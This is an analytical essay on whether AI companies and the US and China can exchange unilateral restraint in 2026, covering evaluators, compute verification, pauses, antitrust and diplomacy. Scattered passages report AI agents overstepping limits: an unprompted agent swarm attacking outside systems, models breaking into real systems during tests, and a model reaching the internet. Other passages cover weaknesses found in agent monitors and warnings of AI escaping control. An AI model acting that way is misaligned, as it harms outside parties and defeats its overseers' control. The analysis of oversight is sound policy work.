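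Training clusters fall somewhere between the two. They are large industrial sites, but the same chips may do permitted research, run commercial products and serve the military. To check that a training run stayed under a limit, an inspector might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The inspector would also learn how quickly the country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

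An inspector who learns why a rival's training run went well can use that knowledge to train a better model. Access meant to confirm that one side has slowed down could therefore speed up the other side's work.

Daley doubts that better monitoring tools will solve the problem, because power and chip data that can expose a forbidden run can also reveal a laboratory's schedule. A government worried about this will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and lets opponents of the agreement in the other country demand more access. He wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether a country is complying and that let the inspected side audit what the inspectors collected and kept. He calls this "filterability", and concedes that nobody knows whether it can work for frontier compute against a hostile state.

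Companies have another option. They can show everything to an outsider who competes with none of them, and let that outsider publish only conclusions.

### What embedded evaluators have seen

Amodei presented the embedded evaluators he promised in September as this kind of intermediary. They would check that Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

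METR had already worked with AI companies on narrower terms. For a 2025 review, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key staff. In a pilot exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In two separate projects, METR staff spent three weeks testing the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new weaknesses at both. A Redwood Research employee worked with METR on the OpenAI test.

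Anthropic said on 15 October 2026 that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with others. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

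OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but argues that the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's pledge.

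In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, even though Anthropic had given the outside evaluators extra non-public material.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. METR published the review on 20 October, but the reviewers didn't have employee-like access because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new terms. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities,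 not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers could therefore partly confirm Anthropic's conclusion but not its account of why the models were safe. They also came to a less favourable view of the company's monitoring than the public evidence suggested, because the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. A competitor reading only the public report would have had no way to correct its more favourable impression. Even the reviewers could judge only what Anthropic had included, and had no chance to look for problems it had left out or hadn't noticed.

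METR then looked at AI research and development with much fuller access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), comes closest so far to an outside measurement of a developer's pace. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could accelerate other developers. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. METR said much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

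Anthropic had requested no redactions in the October review, although it could have vetoed the whole review. So when METR saw more, it could publish a smaller share of what mattered. We would expect this from Coe and Vaynman's argument, and Anthropic's reason was sensible for a company that wants the field to slow down.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove. Companies rarely share details with competitors privately, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents. If evaluators publish only verdicts, scientists can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Her proposal is partly compatible with Anthropic's redactions, because a company could publish how it monitors its agents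 while withholding what makes its training efficient. But evidence about the pace of research is probably the hardest to separate from those training details, and a rival would need that evidence most.

Giving evaluators access can also help before they find anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth case in a set that its scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

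Competitors may still refuse to believe an evaluator. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that sceptics in the industry point to many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, which they expect competitors to find unacceptable. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, so it needn't rely on any one company for income. But critics also object to staff who used to work at the AI companies, and to funders who care mainly about existential risk.

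Doubts about an evaluator's independence make its confirmation less convincing. Suppose, for illustration, that a competitor thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is keeping its promise to pause. An honest evaluator would confirm 95% of real pauses and mistakenly confirm 10% of false ones, so its confirmation would raise the competitor's confidence to about 90%. If the competitor thinks there is a 40% chance that the evaluator is captured and would confirm anything, the same confirmation would raise its confidence to only about 68%.

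Secrets could also leak from evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data in May. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets will be an attractive target.

### Checking compute

Evaluators depend on a company's cooperation, and two hostile governments may not accept each other's choice of evaluator. Researchers have proposed checking the chips in such cases. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute and let monitors follow it. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep records that they couldn't alter without leaving a trace. A joint technical body would compare the records with lists of chips and other evidence, and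 ask for access to a site if the records didn't match.

The most ambitious form of verification is attestation, in which each chip signs a record of its own work with a secret key that its owner can't extract. An inspector can check the signature, which any change to the record would invalidate. Cryptography could in principle also let the owner prove a single statement, such as that a run used fewer than 10²⁷ operations, without revealing the data, code or model.

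Some Nvidia data-centre chips can already sign a report on the firmware they are running, so a cloud customer can check that the machine is in its proper state. But getting a trustworthy count of training operations across 100,000 chips is much harder, especially if the owner is a government that can take chips apart. Daley reports that recent work measured and reduced how much information leaks in six narrow verification tasks. That work didn't show that the method would work across a whole monitoring system that a state was trying to defeat.

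Limits built into chips are also partly proven. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia sold chips in China with slower connections between them, which shows that manufacturers can restrict a chip at the factory. The Chinese developer DeepSeek still trained its strong V3 model on about 2,000 of these chips. A restriction that rivals could confirm and lift together would need much more development, as would the Berkeley group's chips that run models but can't usefully train them.

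Even perfect records would cover only the chips that inspectors know about. A state could build a secret cluster or spread one run across several firms and countries. A developer could also comply with the limit and still get a model it was meant to prevent, because its training had become more efficient. Models can also gain abilities without a new training run by using more computing time on each answer. Daley still thinks training compute is reasonable to monitor for now, because a big run needs many chips and a lot of power and leaves evidence before the model is finished.

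Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare verifying AI restraint with verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, and trained experts on both sides could check the readings against an objective standard. There is no comparable measurement of whether an AI model is dangerous, and methods for looking inside models can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

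Engineers alone cannot decide how much checking is enough. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which critics of a test ban argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was, so opponents assumed the worst and supporters stressed the difficulties. Opponents of a compute agreement could likewise assume the worst about any imaginable way of splitting up a training run.

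A legislature may want near-certainty before it ratifies a treaty that binds the country for years, but the side that initiates GRIT needs only enough evidence to decide whether to take the next small step. It can therefore rely on checks that a treaty's opponents would reject, as long as it can undo the step quickly.

### Which steps rivals could read now

Rivals can already see that a company has postponed a release if it named the model and the release date before announcing the delay. They can also see that it has admitted evaluators, because the evaluators can confirm their access and its terms. Rivals would also notice a cancelled data centre or chip order, though perhaps only after some months, and the company couldn't easily reverse the cancellation.

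Outsiders can't see whether a developer has paused training or delayed using a model internally, but the evaluators already working at Anthropic could confirm such steps with a fairly small change. The company would have to make a promise that they could check with a yes or no, for example that no researcher will use a named model to develop its successor before a certain date. It would also have to agree beforehand that the evaluators could publish the answer without redactions. The answer would reveal almost nothing about how the company trains its models, and METR has already been free to publish its highest-level conclusions when it couldn't publish the evidence. Since METR also has an agreement with OpenAI, it could perhaps confirm both companies' steps, if OpenAI gave it enough access.

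A compute cap would also require companies to agree on what counts as one training run and to let someone compare their records with all the chips they own or rent. Chip limits would require manufacturers and governments to agree on a design, and they would want to see it survive a serious attempt by a state to defeat it.

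## Can competing companies return each other's restraint?

Competing companies can return each other's restraint, but up to early December 2026 they mostly responded to each other with statements. When one chief executive called for a slower pace, rivals agreed in public within hours. Twelve days after OpenAI published data on its own progress, Anthropic published similar data. Both companies also paused or postponed training, but each gave its own reasons, and neither described its decision as a response to the other's.

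Secrecy only partly explains why competing companies have difficulty returning each other's restraint, since evaluators already working at Anthropic could confirm a pause there. Companies also face several rivals at once, lose money when they hold back, and may break the law if they agree to slow down together.

### Promises made before 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the best-known early promise of unilateral restraint. It sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be and listed the safeguards each level needed. If its models were about to need safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until they were. The policy allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly, but not in response to ordinary competition.

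OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This looks like Amodei's race to the top, but the two companies may have been responding as much to the British government as to Anthropic, because the government had asked the leading companies to publish such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and press reports said it had dropped its promise to pause alone. The new wording seems to support this. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an appendix under which the company will "delay AI development and deployment as needed". The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a lead.

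Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead and needs four months to make a model safe. It would wait all four months under its 2023 policy but could go ahead after two under its 2026 policy. If its nearest rival also stopped for two months, the lead would last longer and Anthropic could wait the full four. The 2026 policy is a much weaker promise, but under it a rival's restraint can have some effect on Anthropic's.

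AINews reported in 2025 that OpenAI might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rest of the industry's. A company following Osgood would also want to say how it would respond if a rival became more careful.

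### From OpenAI's August pause to Anthropic's November delay

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company responded. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models in training, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

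Anthropic did not follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported its position that it didn't need to slow down. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

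Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September, after OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

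Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next morning. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He also warned that a swarm like the one in July, but with more capable models, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Of the essay's three steps, Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first, embedded evaluators.

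Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported the times of the replies to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed work. Neither Musk nor Hassabis committed in his reply to doing anything by a certain date.

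Altman went further than the others and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, as Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reported that day. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that he saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

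OpenAI paused again eight days later, for reasons that had little to do with Sacks. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had done poorly in alignment tests. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

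On 29 September the White House issued its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends outside evaluators. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three pacing proposals the companies were discussing, and predicted that he would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable, at its highest setting, first among all models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

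On 30 November Amodei announced two further steps. Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also adopt the 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

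A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, asked developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to loosen them only as safety methods improve. They did not adopt a waiting period. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

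### Two companies publish their scores

In the clearest case of one company answering another's act, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, the prediction error that METR analysed, on 22 November. He proposed using such a measure to set common limits and linked to Amodei's September essay. He admitted that publishing the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thanked him for sharing more than Anthropic had.

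Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This exchange fits Osgood's pattern quite well because OpenAI gave something up, explained why, asked others to join, and got a comparable act within two weeks. Kokotajlo's remark also suggests how the race to the top might work, since Anthropic would not want to look less open than OpenAI.

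But nobody trained a model more slowly as a result. A company also can't tell from the two curves which developer is ahead, because each developer measures loss on its own private code. The numbers could differ even on the same text, because models read text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does.

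A limit on loss per token can treat equally good models differently if their developers divide text into tokens differently. In an invented example, two models predict the same document with the same total loss, 760. The first model's developer divides the document into 1,000 tokens, so the loss per token is 0.76. The second divides it into 1,250, so the loss per token is about 0.61. If the companies had agreed to stop when loss per token fell to 0.70, the second would have to stop and the first could continue.

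Developers could fix that problem fairly easily, for example by measuring loss per word on a shared test. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, raised a harder problem in his reply. If developers cap only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he fears may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because OpenAI gave o1 much more training after pretraining. Weapons laboratories similarly moved their tests underground after 1963.

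### Scoring the steps against Osgood's rules

| Step | Kind | How well it fits the rules | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Act | Poorly: OpenAI gave the details afterwards, and outsiders couldn't check | Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down |
| Anthropic's pledge on evaluators, 12 September | Act, about a month after the promise | Well: announced first, unconditional, and easy to confirm | OpenAI promised the same that day and signed narrower agreements on 16 November |
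| Replies of Musk and Hassabis, 12 September | Words in answer to words | Hardly: no step to carry out | Nothing to answer |
| OpenAI's September pause | Act | Poorly: an incident forced it | No declared answer |
| OpenAI's loss record, 22 November | Act of disclosure | Well, though it restrained nothing | Anthropic published its own record on 4 December |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Act | Partly: it cost something, but Anthropic revealed it when it was already under way | No declared answer by 4 December |
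| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Promise of an act | Fairly well: small, announced first, and able to grow | OpenAI proposed capability limits instead |

The main problems with the pauses are bad timing and unclear motives. OpenAI did not announce its August pause beforehand and stopped training after its models had broken into other people's systems, so a competitor could reasonably see the pause as a repair. Anthropic's delay had no such trigger, so it is better evidence of the company's intentions. But OpenAI would have needed to hear about the delay before 30 November to respond in kind.

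Anthropic's steps grew between September and November, from admitting evaluators to postponing a training run. In a GRIT programme they would have grown because rivals responded, but Amodei's stated reason was that AI was surpassing people in one domain after another. OpenAI's only direct response by November was its narrower agreements with assessors.

Anthropic has partly answered Sacks's challenge by letting in evaluators and delaying a model when no law required it to do either. The delay ran past the midterm elections of 3 November, so an "election-season psyop" is an unlikely explanation. His suspicion of regulatory capture is harder to settle, because both companies still want rules that would bind their competitors too.

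### What holding back costs a company

Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November. Its shares fell below the $83 offer price within days, but on the morning of 30 November, as news of the delay came out, they traded at $98.85, up about 8 percent. One morning of trading isn't enough to tell whether investors approved, but they evidently didn't rush to sell.

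Investors might react worse to a longer pause. The LessWrong post on Anthropic's policy describes a hypothetical pause in which the company loses perhaps $2 billion a day in market value and managers choose the cheapest technical fix that lets them continue. The figure is a guess, but the incentive seems real, and a listed company faces it every trading day.

Companies also commit money to chips and buildings years ahead, and they must pay whether or not they train anything. A company that owns $100 billion of chips that last five years loses $20 billion of their value a year, or about $2.3 billion over six weeks. It would waste all of that only if the chips stood idle, and a developer can usually find other work for them. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A training pause costs such a company less than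 it seems to, so a competitor may suspect that the company paused to free up chips for its customers.

There is little evidence on how customers respond to restraint. Amodei says that some reward responsible practices, as job candidates do. The replies to his and Altman's posts of 30 November were mostly hostile, judging by the selection that InfoQ, a technology news site, translated into Chinese. One user hoped Google would crush both companies, and another complained that OpenAI wanted everyone to slow down so that its own models would look less bad. People who reply to executives online are a poor sample of paying customers. Still, subscribers can change chatbots in minutes, so a company that postpones a model risks losing them.

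Google may already be gaining from recursive self-improvement. *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites a Financial Times report of 29 November on Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind. He partly credited progress in recursive self-improvement for the recent gains in Google's Gemini models and their faster releases. Eleven weeks earlier, Hassabis had endorsed an essay that named recursive self-improvement as a main reason to slow down.

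Having several rivals makes reciprocation harder, even if each is fairly trustworthy. In the invented assurance game described earlier, a player should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose a company needs every rival to hold back and gives each a 90 percent chance of doing so. With one rival, it should hold back. With four, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, which is just below the threshold. This calculation treats the rivals' choices as independent. In practice, one company's pause may encourage the next, as an initiator hopes, but one company's defection can also give the others an excuse to defect.

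### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. For customers, an agreement to improve products more slowly is something like an agreement to raise prices.

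In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that postpones its own model for its own reasons has made no agreement, and, as the Supreme Court said in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), courts don't infer one merely because its competitors then do the same. OpenAI's August pause therefore carries about as little antitrust risk as a slowdown can.

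Returning a competitor's restraint can be legally risky because an illegal agreement need not be written or spoken. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter asking for the same restrictions, and each could see that the others had received it. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy based on this evidence. A public invitation to coordinate can lead to enforcement action by itself. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to signal terms for ending a price war.

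If a company follows GRIT, each public invitation and each larger step after a rival's answer makes the exchange look more like an agreement. The riskiest form is a conditional offer, "we will stop if you stop". George Bunn and David Holloway found such offers behind most of the successful exchanges between governments, but a company lawyer would probably advise against them.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Official encouragement doesn't help much either. In 1940 the Court held that federal officials' knowledge and approval did not excuse a price-fixing scheme by oil companies. The White House accord is voluntary, so it would probably not protect companies that agreed on a joint pause. Companies are allowed to lobby together for a law, however,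 even one that would restrict competition.

In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic was then suggesting. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the question. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

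The subscribers have a hard case to make. Musk's three words hardly amount to a contract, and because the companies kept releasing new models, it is difficult to say what customers lost. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because the plaintiffs may get to read the companies' internal messages, and executives who expect that will write fewer of them. The suit gives companies a reason to prefer separate steps with public explanations, which is close to how Osgood wanted initiatives to begin.

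### Are the steps big enough to answer?

Häggström thinks the 14-day wait achieves almost nothing. He supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of models before one can escape its control, and that all progress stops during each wait. The policy would then delay disaster by 6 × 14, or 84 days. By the same calculation, the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Both figures are too high, as Häggström more or less says of his own, because researchers keep working with older models during the wait. Lifland's group allowed for that and estimated that the longer wait would delay disaster by about two months.

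Amodei replies that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one, and gives people time to study the new model first. He also says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Reece (2026), a software developer, agrees in the blog post *Today's AI safety posts* that 14 days could limit the "recursive" part of self-improvement. The argument has some merit, because a fixed wait matters more as progress speeds up. If a company trains a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait takes up less than a sixth of the cycle, but it would take up nearly half if AI shortened the cycle to 30 days.

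Anthropic's six-week training delay is harder to dismiss. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's defence that it is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right relative to the pace of the race, but six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, and in his September essay he hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research.

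In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of racing towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top, which he says pulls its rivals into both races. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor trade, especially as a company can set an example from second place. He also wonders whether job candidates name a safety practice partly because they know Anthropic likes to hear it, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

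Amodei responds to the charge that Anthropic is racing by saying it has often given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this, but says it doesn't always.

Altman and Brockman answer a different complaint, that a company afraid of its own technology should stop. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but that careful companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. They also say their September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is fair, but a company that waits for shared rules before slowing further has not said what it would do while other companies refuse them.

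Anthropic's delay is a specific step that its competitors can reciprocate until January. One of them could postpone a named training run for the same six weeks, tell the public why, and let evaluators confirm the delay. This would be a bigger sacrifice than publishing a loss curve, but the two companies would not have to speak to each other.

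## Can the United States and China exchange unilateral steps on AI?

Two governments can discuss a joint slowdown without breaking antitrust law, so in that respect the United States and China could reciprocate each other's restraint more easily than OpenAI and Anthropic can. As of early December 2026, they had hardly tried. They had promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches and major military operations, and agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. But neither had slowed AI development at home and asked the other to follow. The strongest measures, American limits on chips, aim to slow China.

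### What the two governments have done

The closest thing to a successful GRIT exchange on AI concerns nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States declared that a person would always take part in decisions to use them, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In May 2024 an American arms control official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. That November in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

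The United States moved alone, invited a matching act and got one from China. But neither government gave up anything it wanted, since no leader wants a machine to launch the country's missiles, and neither can check what happens inside the other's command system. The promise also leaves a lot of room for other uses of AI in nuclear command and communications, where the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing calls a complete ban unrealistic. An AI system that warns a president that an attack is under way could matter as much as one that launches the missiles.

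Broader talks were less successful. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the channel lapsed when the American administration changed, and that the Lima statement was the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached by then.

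Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again. When Xi visited Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue".

The press has compared the channel to the nuclear hotline of 1963, but it is still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who will staff it, which incidents count, or what either side should do after a warning. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise, but the two governments have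 not said publicly whether Washington would report a similar intrusion into a Chinese system. Even a working channel would restrain them very little. Using it might embarrass a government or reveal a weakness, but its companies could go on training models as before.

Trump has meanwhile rejected slowing down. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also thought that winning would help with the risks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that under a moratorium "China will overlap us" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the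 two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Xi's calls for caution on AI are weak evidence that China would restrain itself, because a country that is behind gains if the country ahead slows down. They would be more credible if a Chinese company delayed some of its AI work at his request.

On the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen, a new American chip rule took effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using advanced American chips now need a licence if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, from which they might reach China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's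 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also speaks for the American side in the AI dialogue.

The rule costs American chipmakers some sales, but it does not restrain American AI development. A government can reasonably want to keep chips from a rival while discussing safety with it. But Osgood wanted initiators to present each step as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and Beijing could hardly have seen that week's events that way.

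China's draft export controls of 16 October are harder to classify. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's October report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, says they would restrict companies that deploy listed models overseas, though not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The draft therefore limits what Chinese companies share abroad but lets them develop models as fast as they like at home. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and the draft asked nothing of the United States.

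In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay suggests that people close to the leadership fear losing control of AI, which an assurance game would require. But it contains no commitments, and Beijing has an interest in sounding worried while it is behind the United States.

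After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that a human must be involved in launching any major military operation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he insisted competition would not affect this agreement, and that in the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The agreement goes beyond the Lima statement because it would also cover conventional operations. But a commander who approves a list of AI-selected targets in a few seconds would still meet the requirement for human involvement.

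| Act | Does it restrain the side that took it? | Does it invite an answer? | Did an answer come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pledge on nuclear launches, 2022 | Slightly | Yes, publicly from May 2024 | Yes, from China in November 2024 |
| Trump's rejection of slowing, September 2026 | No | No | Xi went on urging coordination |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Barely | Both sides agreed to it together | Both still have to make it work |
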